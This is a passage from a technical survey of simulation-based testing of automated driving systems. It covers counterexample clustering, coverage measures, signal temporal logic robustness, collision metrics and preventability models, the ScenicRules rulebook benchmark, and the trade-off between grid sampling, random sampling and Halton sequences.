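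Clustering is one way to find them. The program treats each counterexample as a point in the parameter space and groups points that lie close together. It first has to put the parameters on a common scale, because in the right turn, for example, one second is an eighth of the range for the starting delay but half the range for the pause. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) uses clustering to identify the critical areas within a single logical scenario. For parameters whose values have no natural order, such as colour, VerifAI instead looks for the values that occur most often among the counterexamples.

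Fremont and colleagues grouped their 1,294 simulations by eye, using plots. They chose seven concrete scenarios to repeat on the real test track: two failures, three safe runs close to failures, and two safe runs surrounded only by other safe runs.

| Concrete scenario | Starting delay | Distance before stopping | Pause | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10.54 s | 4.50 m | 2.67 s | fails |
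| F2 | 11.53 s | 4.24 m | 2.93 s | fails |
| M1 | 8.50 s | 4.23 m | 2.13 s | passes, near failures |
| M2 | 8.77 s | 5.02 m | 1.96 s | passes, near failures |
| M3 | 9.97 s | 4.92 m | 1.03 s | passes, near failures |
| S1 | 7.64 s | 6.88 m | 2.85 s | passes |
| S2 | 8.39 s | 6.33 m | 2.50 s | passes |

Another approach is to fit a rule that separates failures from safe runs. Engineers can read and discuss a rule more easily than a cloud of points, but when there is too little data, several rules may fit it. The rule "the delay is longer than 10 seconds" sorts all seven scenarios correctly. So does "the pause is longer than 2.6 seconds and the distance is shorter than 5 metres". The two rules give different answers for a delay of 12 seconds with a distance of 6.5 metres, so simulating that point would count against one of them. Using all 1,294 results would narrow the choice much further,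 but a rule still needs testing on points that were not used to fit it. Some search methods fit such rules, as decision trees, during the search.

Neither method shows that the failures in a group have the same cause. Fremont and colleagues ran scenario F1 four times on the test track, and two of the runs violated the specification. After replaying the recorded data, they attributed one violation to Apollo failing to detect the pedestrian for at least a second and the other to its planner switching back and forth between yielding and overtaking. If one concrete scenario can expose two different faults, so can a cluster of scenarios. Developers need to look at what the software did in several of the group's runs before treating the group as a single defect.

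### What coverage measures count

Testers also use parameters to judge how much of a space they have tested. The simplest measure is the share of cells that contain at least one test. With many parameters there are too many cells to cover, so a common substitute is to cover only every combination of values of any two parameters, or any three. For 50 yes-or-no categories, covering all combinations takes $2^{50}$ tests, about a thousand trillion. Covering every pair takes at most 4,900, according to a bound given by Cheng and Yan. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this kind of measure to classes such as speed bands and levels of road friction.

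*Paracosm* (2019), which presents a language and tool for testing driving systems, uses such combinations only for discrete parameters. For continuous ones, it checks whether the tests leave any large gaps. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) first covers all pairs of discrete values, then uses falsification to search the continuous parameters for runs on the edge of a collision.

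A more flexible approach is to let the results determine the regions. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, GUARD, that divides the parameter space without a fixed grid. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results between tested points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. In the braking example, GUARD would estimate the curve instead of covering it with squares.

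SCOUT measures coverage of real driving by counting types of conflict instead of parameter values. A conflict is an event with a raised risk of a crash, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path. Yildiz and colleagues took 68 conflict types from a large study of human drivers and left out those that involve only one vehicle, such as running off the road.

The researchers had 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles. A mostly automatic tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them. The researchers trained a large vision-language model on these labels, and it labelled the rest. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce the large model's labels from sensor data that the vehicles' software had already processed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model.

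SCOUT's average F1 score across the categories was 0.80, close to the large model's 0.84. F1 combines the share of actual conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real, and a perfect score is 1. On average, almost one in five of the conflicts SCOUT reported was wrong. For a rare type of conflict, a few mistaken labels could make a gap in the data look filled. SCOUT also records only that a conflict occurred, so a fleet could reach full coverage by encountering each type once, even if its vehicles handled them badly.

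Full coverage of any of these measures means that no category on the list went untested. That is useful, because a gap tells testers where to go next. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) calculated that one test suite had covered only about 33% of the possible feature space. But even at full coverage, the remaining risk is unknown, according to Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. That risk is the failure probability in real traffic. Split into cells, it is

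$$\text{risk}=\sum_i P_i\,q_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the chance that real traffic produces a scenario in cell $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of those scenarios that fail. Coverage says nothing about $P_i$, and a single passed test only shows that at least one point in the cell is safe.

The braking example shows that tests can cover every cell of a grid and still miss many failures. The 25 midpoint tests cover every cell, and 14 of them pass. If an engineer then restricted the car to the 14 cells that passed, it would still crash in about 12% of the combinations of speed and distance in those cells, assuming all are equally likely.

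*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) uses a stricter measure, the verified volume of the parameter space. A tested point has no volume, so simulations score zero unless an argument extends their results to the points around them. In the braking example, the argument about the fastest, nearest corner extends the results to the whole of the nine cells in which the car always stops, which make up 36% of the space.

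Coverage can also fall without anyone deleting a test. If a failure leads developers to split a class or add a category, such as snow on the road, the old tests may not cover the new combinations. Cheng and Yan show that a suite with 100% coverage of pairs can then need more tests to return to 100%. The earlier figure was correct for the old categories, but the failure showed that they were too coarse.

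## What counts as a failure and how close a run came to one

Whether a run passes or fails depends on the specification. For the right turn with the hesitating pedestrian, the specification was $\mathbf{G}(dist > 2.5\ \text{m})$, which means "the distance is always greater than 2.5 metres". Fremont and colleagues wrote it in metric temporal logic, which adds time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Many other researchers use signal temporal logic, a similar logic for signals with real-number values, such as speeds. Both logics also have $\mathbf{F}$, meaning "eventually", and either symbol can have a time window, so $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some point in the next 3 seconds".

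### From a formula to a number

A monitor calculates the robustness value of a trace by working outwards from the innermost parts of the formula. These are predicates, which are comparisons such as $dist > 2.5$. A predicate's value is the margin by which it holds, here $dist - 2.5$. Each operator then combines the values of the parts inside it. In the table, $\rho(\varphi,t)$ is the value of a formula $\varphi$ at time $t$.

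| Formula | Robustness value at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| Predicate $f(x) \ge 0$ | $f(x(t))$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (always) | smallest $\rho(\varphi,t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | largest $\rho(\varphi,t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |

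Chang and colleagues give these formulas in an appendix, except the one for "or", which appears in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). "Always" takes the smallest value because one bad moment breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the largest because the requirement only has to be met once.

Fremont and colleagues chose seven concrete scenarios for the test track. In the simulation of one of them, F2, the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian was 1.91 metres. The margin at that moment was $1.91 - 2.5 = -0.59$, the smallest of the run, so the run's robustness value is −0.59. In M1, which passed, the smallest distance was 4.05 metres and the robustness value is +1.55.

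Longer requirements work the same way. Suppose that whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres, the car must slow to 2 metres per second or less within 3 seconds. "If A, then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(dist \ge 10 \ \text{ or }\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(speed \le 2)\big).$$

If the pedestrian is 8 metres away and the car's lowest speed in the next 3 seconds is 1.5 m/s, the value at that moment is $\max(8-10,\ 2-1.5)=0.5$, and the requirement holds. If the lowest speed is 5 m/s instead, the value is $\max(-2,-3)=-2$, and the requirement fails.

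A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness value is positive and violates it if the value is negative, as *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proves for a more general logic. If the value is zero, the trace may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, at exactly 2.5 metres, a car satisfies "at least 2.5" and violates "more than 2.5", but the robustness value is zero in both cases.

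The robustness value measures how far the trace was from a violation, not how far the parameters were from a failure. In simulation, scenario M3 had a higher robustness value than S1 (3.35 against 2.95), although M3 was close to failures in the parameter space and S1 was not. A small change in timing might therefore cause a violation in M3.

### How the formula steers the search

Many active samplers look for settings that lower the robustness value, so the way a tester writes the formula affects where the samplers search. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the car hit the pedestrian doesn't show which settings came closer to a failure, because a miss by 10 centimetres scores the same as a miss by 10 metres. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) notes that such verdicts don't suit hill-climbing, which makes small changes and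 keeps those that improve a score. The robustness value does suit hill-climbing, and the paper credits it to 2006 work by Fainekos and Pappas.

A numerical score can also stop changing as a failure gets worse. Chang and colleagues first scored how badly a car had left the road by the area of the car that was off the road. That area stops growing once the whole car is off, however far the car travels, so they added the squared distance from the road to the score.

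Taking a minimum or maximum keeps only one term. In the example with the 10-metre limit, the value is −2 whether the car slows to 5 m/s or passes at 15 m/s, because the distance term is the maximum both times. "Always" similarly keeps only the value at the worst moment of the trace. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) compares a trace that comes close to a violation once, at 48 seconds, with one that comes equally close at both 20 and 48 seconds. The usual method gives both the same value, although the second trace is worse.

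That paper also considers adding the margins up instead, but long safe stretches can then offset one very dangerous moment. For example, margins of 0.1, 9 and 9 metres add up to 18.1 metres, while three margins of 2 metres add up to 6, so the run with the 0.1-metre margin would count as safer.

The choice of units can also change which margin is the smallest number. Suppose a specification requires a minimum distance and a minimum time to collision, and a run meets them with margins of 0.2 metres and 0.5 seconds, so the distance margin is smaller. If the tester records distances in centimetres, the margins become 20 and 0.5, and the time margin is smaller. The verdict stays the same, but a sampler might now look for violations of the time requirement instead of the distance requirement.

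Testers usually make margins in different units comparable by dividing each margin by the range its signal can take. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales robustness values to between 0 and 1. Its scale can vary with the trace, so a lower scaled value doesn't always mean that the run came closer to a violation in absolute terms. In practice, the paper fixes a range for each signal, so the tester must choose how many metres count as much as one second.

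Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, showed how much the way requirements are combined can matter. Five other vehicles drove towards an intersection, and the ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from each. When the researchers joined the five requirements with "or", so that a run failed only if it broke all five, one of VerifAI's active samplers found no counterexample. The robustness value of this formula depends only on the vehicle that keeps the largest distance, so a near-collision with the other four does not lower it. A sampler that treated the requirements as separate objectives broke up to five in one run. Because the sampler was also different, the formula may not explain the whole difference.

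### Distance or time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds, while a car 2 metres away and closing at 0.5 m/s has a TTC of 4 seconds. By this measure the first car is in more danger, even though it is farther away. TTC is undefined when the gap isn't closing, so it can't measure the danger of tailgating at a constant distance.

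TTC also depends on assumptions about how the car and the other road user will move. For other vehicles, Chang and colleagues assume that both keep their current velocity. For pedestrians and cyclists, they assume that the person suddenly stops and the car carries on.

Fremont and colleagues recorded both measures in 23 runs on the real test track. These are four of the runs:

| Run | Smallest distance | Smallest TTC | Outcome |
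|---|---|---|---|
| F1, run 1 | 2.06 m | 2.10 s | collision |
| F2, run 3 | 1.58 m | 1.20 s | violation, no collision |
| M3, run 1 | 1.94 m | 0.75 s | violation, no collision |
| S1, run 1 | 2.79 m | 1.32 s | pass |

Only one of the 23 runs resulted in a collision. Two other runs had smaller distances than the collision run, and six had smaller times to collision (TTC), including one that passed.

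The distance is misleading because it is measured from the car's centre, and a car is longer than it is wide. A pedestrian 2.06 metres from the centre is touching the bumper if directly ahead, while one 1.58 metres away directly to the side is still more than half a metre from the door. Fremont and colleagues planned to measure from surface to surface instead, which would fix this. The TTC was probably high because the car was moving slowly. In the run that ended in a collision, the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward, and at about 1 m/s a gap of 2 metres still gives a TTC of 2 seconds.

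Neither distance nor time to collision is a good substitute for the other. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping uses both, setting a minimum distance for following another car and a time-to-collision threshold for a car that cuts in.

### Violations that are not the system's fault

If a car in the next lane swerves into the ego vehicle half a second before impact, the run violates any minimum-distance requirement but shows little about the driving system, because hardly any system could have reacted in time. Searches tend to find such runs because, when a sampler controls the other car, driving it straight into the ego vehicle is an easy way to lower the robustness value.

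One way to filter out these runs is to put a simulated human driver in the same situation. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for Regulation 157, calls a scenario preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" would avoid the collision. The regulation provides two models of such a driver as guidance, and both can only brake.

In the first model, the driver starts to notice a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

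Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and a car cuts in at a steady 30 km/h, so the gap closes at 8.3 m/s. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres before the driver brakes, by 4.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 2.4 metres more before the speeds match. These distances total 16.5 metres, so a collision is preventable if the car cuts in 17 metres ahead but not if it cuts in 16 metres ahead.

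A computer might react faster. If it needed 0.5 seconds before braking, it could avoid the collision from about 11 metres. UNECE accepts that a system may prevent some scenarios that the regulation labels unpreventable. A tester who discards every run that the simulated driver fails would therefore also discard some failures that a good system should avoid. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* points out that even when a collision is unavoidable, the system can make it less severe. The speed at impact is therefore still worth recording.

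The second model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. In an example with the same two speeds, the other car is 40 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the side, drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane at 0.3 m/s. If both cars are 5 metres long, the model predicts that their paths may conflict and brakes gently, at about 1.8 m/s². The first model does not brake yet because the TTC is 4.8 seconds. But a driver who drifts at 0.3 m/s may only be wandering within the lane.

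*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in American traffic. In each, another car cut in and a human driver braked in time to avoid a crash. The researchers reconstructed the cars' movements and replaced the human driver with each model in turn.

| Response compared with the human driver | First model | Second model |
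|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

Under the first model, three collisions that real drivers prevented would have counted as unpreventable. Olleja and colleagues conclude that this model does not represent a competent and careful driver, as it is supposed to, and that the second seems overly careful. Their sample is small and leaves out drivers who steered or were distracted. It also contains only near-crashes, so it could not show the first model avoiding a crash that a human driver had failed to avoid. This probably makes little difference, because only 3 of the 685 events from which they drew the sample were crashes.

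A single driver model also can't represent the differences between drivers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead estimates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver would avoid a collision, and calls the collision preventable if that probability is above a threshold. This gives no sharp line between preventable and unpreventable collisions, so someone has to choose the threshold. A driver model's result can also change when a tester describes the same scenario with different parameters, as de Gelder and Op den Camp found.

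Human drivers are likely to remain the standard of comparison. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026. The rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

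### Blame and avoidability

Testers can also filter runs by who was to blame. A literature review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), describes a search that counted every collision, and its users later found that the pedestrian was responsible for some of them. Another search counted only collisions in which the ego vehicle drove into the car ahead, so its users did not have to determine blame. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) similarly instructs a language model not to write scenarios in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind.

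This last filter keeps the tests focused on the ego vehicle's own braking distance, but it can hide a real fault. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the search will not report the collision.

Who is to blame for a collision is a separate question from whether the system could have avoided it. A pedestrian who crosses on red is at fault, but a car with 50 metres to spare should still stop. Regulation 157, in the copy on the legal website Lexploria, requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, whoever is to blame.

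Avoidability checks test whether the ego vehicle could have prevented a collision, but simple ones give odd results. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last 2 seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance is $v^2/(2 \times 6.5) + 1.5$ metres, with no reaction time, which gives 18.8 metres at 15 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, one second before impact, the ego vehicle can't stop in time. Taken literally, the definition still makes this collision avoidable, because the road was clear half a second earlier. The paper describes its rate of avoidable collisions as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable weakness.

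*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable only if the camera and the lidar both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, and it excludes all other collisions. That makes sense when a building hides the other car. But if the perception software misses a clearly visible pedestrian in seven of the 60 frames, the rule could exclude the failure that a tester most wants to find.

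A more convincing check is to look for a safe path that the ego vehicle could have taken, as *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) does for scenarios that ended in a collision. Finding one proves that the collision was avoidable in the simulation, but not that a driver could have known which path to take, because the check uses the other road users' future movements.

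### ScenicRules: 19 rules in order of priority

A driving system has to do more than avoid collisions, and its goals can conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that broke a lane-keeping rule by swerving towards the next lane to avoid hitting a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Their benchmark, ScenicRules, released in February 2026, therefore combines Scenic programs with 19 rules and an order of priority among them.

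| Subject | Rules for the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Don't hit pedestrians or cyclists (1) or vehicles (2) |
| Position on the road | Stay on the drivable area (3), on the correct side (4), in the lane (14) and near its centre (15) |
| Time to collision | Keep it above a threshold for pedestrians and cyclists (5) and for vehicles (7) |
| Distance | Keep clear of pedestrians and cyclists off the road (8) and on it (9), and of vehicles ahead (10), to the left (11) and to the right (12) |
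| Speed | Slow down when approaching a pedestrian or cyclist (6) and obey the speed limit (13) |
| Progress | Reach the target area (16) |
| Comfort | Limit jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes (17), and acceleration forwards or backwards (18) and sideways (19) |

Each rule has a violation score as well as a verdict. For collisions, the score adds up changes in kinetic energy, so a faster crash usually scores higher.

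A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, in which some rules can rank equally or have no order between them. Nineteen rules allow more than $10^{35}$ orders, so Chang and colleagues sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. Their default order puts safety-critical rules first, road compliance next, and progress and comfort last. A tester can change the order for a particular situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress might outrank staying on the correct side of the road.

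The error value combines the verdicts into one number, the sum of the weights of the broken rules. A rule with $m$ lower-ranked rules has weight $2^m$. In the paper's example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that breaks the top rule, "no collision", and one of the bottom rules, "right clearance", has an error value of $8+1=9$. Breaking all four rules gives 14, so this run scores $9/14$, or about 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1.

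With these weights, each rule counts for more than all the rules below it combined. But the error value uses only the verdicts, not the violation scores, so a light touch at walking pace adds as much to it as a crash at full speed.

Chang and colleagues tested the rules on an existing dataset in which people had compared pairs of driving paths in 92 situations. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of pairs. The median person agreed with the majority roughly 84% of the time, so there was limited room for improvement. The dataset was unsuitable for testing the progress and comfort rules, so this result doesn't support them.

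The exact definition of a rule made some difference. The rulebook's ranking changed in 69 pairs when the researchers required only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road. It changed in only six when they added up the distance violations over time instead of taking the largest.

Tuning the order of the groups for each situation raised agreement to about 86%. In one situation, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to keep the distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. The rules don't yet distinguish violations by the ego vehicle from those by others, and Chang and colleagues suggest that doing so could prevent such mistakes.

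### Choosing the scenarios

The benchmark's program generator can produce more than a million combinations of manoeuvres and positions for up to three other road users. Chang and colleagues chose 100 programs from each of two smaller configurations, one with the ego vehicle and two other vehicles (1,616 possible programs) and one that adds a pedestrian (3,232).

A short code represents each program. For example, [3, A, 1, C, 2] means that the ego vehicle turns right, one car ahead goes straight, and another in the faster lane turns left. The distance between two programs is the number of places in which their codes differ. An algorithm then repeatedly picked the program farthest from all those it had already chosen.

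After the selection, every unchosen program differed from its nearest chosen one in at most two places, which is still enough to change both the position and the manoeuvre of one car. For example, if the car in the faster lane instead came from the opposite direction and went straight on, the program would differ in two places, and the driving system would face a rather different problem. The 27 near-accident programs came from Californian collision reports and didn't go through this selection.

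### When most runs are counterexamples

Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving programs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. One followed a given path with a standard feedback controller. The other was a neural network that MetaDrive's developers had trained by trial and error using a method called PPO. Neither is comparable to a commercial driving system. Each program drove every scenario 30 times with different parameter values, which makes 6,810 runs, at about 20 seconds per run.

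| Scenarios | Driving program | Counterexamples | Average error value (0 to 1) | Combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, without pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| | PPO | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Common, with them | rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| | PPO | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, without them | rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
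| | PPO | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with them | rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| | PPO | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

A run counted as a counterexample if the vehicle broke even a minor rule. The Waymo vehicle's swerve would therefore count if the vehicle left its lane, although swerving was probably the best available response. The rate of counterexamples also depends on thresholds, because no car can drive without any jerk and someone has to decide how much to allow.

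Judging by the error values, many of the counterexamples were probably not collisions. If avoiding collisions with vehicles is the only top-ranked rule, any run that breaks it has an error value above 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The rule-based program's average error value in common scenarios without pedestrians was 0.127, so at most about a quarter of those runs can have included a collision. Of the same runs, 76.6% were counterexamples, so at least two thirds of the counterexamples must have broken only lower-ranked rules.

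The percentages can also mislead readers about which program drove better. In the near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the two programs had similar shares of counterexamples, but the rule-based program's average error value was almost twice as high. In common traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, PPO had many more counterexamples than the rule-based program but nearly the same average error value.

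At such rates, finding a counterexample takes one or two attempts, so it is more useful to know which rules the ego vehicle breaks together. In one scenario, the ego vehicle drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. In one run, the ego vehicle failed to yield and hit the car. In another, it swerved and missed the car but left the drivable area. A developer would treat these as different problems, even though both runs are counterexamples from the same Scenic program.

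The ScenicRules results don't show whether an active search helped. The documentation lists two passive and two active samplers, but Chang and colleagues report results for only one of the active samplers and don't compare it with random draws.

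## Grids, random samples and even spacing as parameters are added

A grid is the simplest way to pick concrete scenarios. The tester chooses a few values for each scenario parameter and simulates every combination. With $n$ values for each of $d$ parameters, this takes $n^d$ simulations, so each added parameter multiplies the number of runs by $n$.

In Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, a motion planner called FrenetiX changed lanes on a motorway. The search had ten variables, although the paper's list of parameters has eleven. A run in the more realistic of two simulators took 320 seconds on average, so a six-hour budget allowed about 70 runs. A grid with five values per parameter would take much longer:

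| Parameters | Runs | Time at 320 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2.2 hours |
| 3 | 125 | 11 hours |
| 5 | 3,125 | 11.6 days |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 99 years |

With only two values per parameter, ten parameters still need 1,024 runs, or nearly four days.

Running only the first part of the grid is a poor way to reduce the number of runs. A program with nested loops changes the last parameter fastest, so after 70 runs of the ten-parameter grid, seven parameters would still have their first value. The tester can instead use a covering array, which is a selection of combinations that includes every pair or triple of parameter values, or run the grid's combinations in random order, which is close to random sampling.

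### The chance of hitting a failure region

Suppose the failure region has a share $p$ of the parameter space, and the sampler draws every point independently and evenly. One draw misses the region with probability $1-p$, and $N$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. In the right turn with the hesitating pedestrian, about 2% of the runs failed. With $p$ at 2%, 70 draws give a 76% chance of finding a failure and 149 draws give a 95% chance, whether there are three parameters or thirty.

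More parameters don't always mean a smaller failure region, either. Dreossi and colleagues also used VerifAI on a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. They varied four parameters, one more than in the right turn, and found 38 failures in 1,000 random draws, almost twice the right turn's share.

But $p$ can depend heavily on the number of parameters that matter. Suppose a failure occurs only if each of five parameters is in a particular fifth of its range. Then

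$$p=\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^5=0.00032,$$

and a 95% chance of a hit takes about 9,360 draws, or 35 days at 320 seconds each. Seventy draws would find the failure only about 2% of the time.

If the tester knew which five parameters mattered, a grid would do better than random sampling. Five values for each parameter make 3,125 runs, and one of these is certain to land in the failure region. In general, a grid that fits such a region needs $1/p$ runs, while random sampling needs about $3/p$ for a 95% chance of landing in it. If the tester doesn't know which five of the ten parameters matter, the full grid needs 9,765,625 runs, but random sampling still needs about 9,360.

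The share also depends on the ranges in the scenario program. If a tester doubled the range of the pedestrian's starting delay and the new half contained no failures, $p$ would fall from 2% to 1%, and the 149 draws would become 299. Nobody knows $p$ before the search, so these figures can't tell a tester when to stop. (The conclusions that a tester can draw from a series of safe runs are a separate subject.)

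### Repeated values

A grid of 1,000 points over three parameters has only ten values of each parameter, each repeated in 100 runs, while a random sample of the same size includes 1,000 values of each. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, made this argument about the settings that researchers choose before training a neural network, such as the learning rate.

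Suppose only a pedestrian's speed matters, and the car fails for speeds in a band that covers 3% of the range. The ten grid values are 10% of the range apart, so there is a 30% chance that one of them falls in the band. If one does, 100 of the 1,000 runs fail, and otherwise none do. Random sampling also averages 30 failures in 1,000 runs, but it draws a new speed for each run, so 99 runs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

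The argument assumes that only a few of the parameters have much influence on the result, which Bergstra and Bengio call low effective dimension. They tested this on eight image-classification tasks with seven settings each. Between one and four settings mattered, depending on the task. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between tasks, so one small grid could not have suited them all. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials.

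Driving scenarios may not have this property, since their parameters are different in kind. One experiment in *Paracosm* suggests that some do. A neural network drove the ego vehicle behind another car in 100 simulations with five parameters. Besides collisions, *Paracosm* counted runs in which the ego vehicle moved less than 5 metres in 15 seconds. The table compares the lower and upper halves of the three continuous parameters, with about 50 runs in each half.

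| Parameter | Collisions (lower, upper half) | Hardly moved (lower, upper half) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog density | 12, 0 | 1, 15 |
| Initial distance to the car ahead | 6, 8 | 9, 7 |
| Top speed of the car ahead | 8, 6 | 9, 7 |

Fog had far more effect than the other two continuous parameters. The network had trained without fog, and in dense fog it barely accelerated. A grid of about 100 runs would have covered fog badly, with only two densities. The number of lanes (two values) and the colour of the car ahead (four) make eight combinations, which allows only two values for each continuous parameter.

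The table can't show effects that need two parameters at once, such as thin fog with a short distance. Whether few parameters matter also depends partly on what counts as a failure. The total number of failures is nearly the same in thin and dense fog (13 and 15), so a specification that combined both kinds of failure would have made fog look unimportant.

### Two measures of evenness

Random points also have a weakness, because they leave gaps and form clumps. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) shows nine random points in a square that leave one quarter of it empty. Nine random points will leave at least one quarter empty about 29% of the time.

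Mathematicians measure such unevenness in two ways, after rescaling every parameter to run from 0 to 1. Discrepancy compares the share of points in a box with the box's volume. In its usual form, star discrepancy, the boxes all start at the corner where every parameter is 0:

$$D^*=\max_{B}\left|\frac{\text{number of points in }B}{N}-\text{volume of }B\right|.$$

(Strictly, this is the upper limit of the differences, since there may be no single box with the largest difference.) Dispersion is the volume of the largest box anywhere in the space that contains no points. Both measures use boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

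Adding 100 runs in one corner of the space can make the discrepancy worse, because that corner is now crowded, but it can't make the dispersion worse. Dispersion matters more for finding failures, since a search misses a failure region only if no run lands in it, while discrepancy matters more for estimating what share of the space fails.

A full grid has high dispersion. With $n$ evenly spaced values per parameter, the gap between two neighbouring values of one parameter is an empty box that is $1/n$ wide and spans the full range of every other parameter, so its volume is $1/n$. With five values for each of ten parameters, a single untested box can therefore fill a fifth of the space after 99 years of simulation.

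Random points avoid such slabs. Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019), in *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*, proved that the average dispersion of $N$ random points in $d$ dimensions, for $N$ greater than $d$, is at most

$$\frac{9d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}.$$

For 9,765,625 random points in ten dimensions, this gives an average dispersion of 0.00014, compared with 0.2 for the grid. About 3,020 random points are enough for an average of 0.2. Hinrichs and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the number of random points needed for a given dispersion grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

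### A Halton sequence by hand

A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills the gaps evenly. It uses a different number base for each parameter, usually the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. To get the sixth point, write 6 in each base, reverse the digits and put them after the point:

- In base 2, 6 is 110. Reversed, this gives 0.011, which is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.
- In base 3, 6 is 20. Reversed, this gives 0.02, which is 2/9.
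- In base 5, 6 is 11. Reversed, this gives 0.11, which is 1/5 + 1/25 = 6/25.

The last digit of a number changes fastest when counting. After the reversal it comes first and has the largest effect, so successive points jump across the range and later ones fall between them. Stretching the fractions to the ranges of the right turn gives these six tests:

| Point | Fractions (bases 2, 3, 5) | Starting delay | Distance before stopping | Pause |
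|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 | 11 s | 5.00 m | 1.40 s |
| 2 | 1/4, 2/3, 2/5 | 9 s | 6.00 m | 1.80 s |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/9, 3/5 | 13 s | 4.33 m | 2.20 s |
| 4 | 1/8, 4/9, 4/5 | 8 s | 5.33 m | 2.60 s |
| 5 | 5/8, 7/9, 1/25 | 12 s | 6.33 m | 1.08 s |
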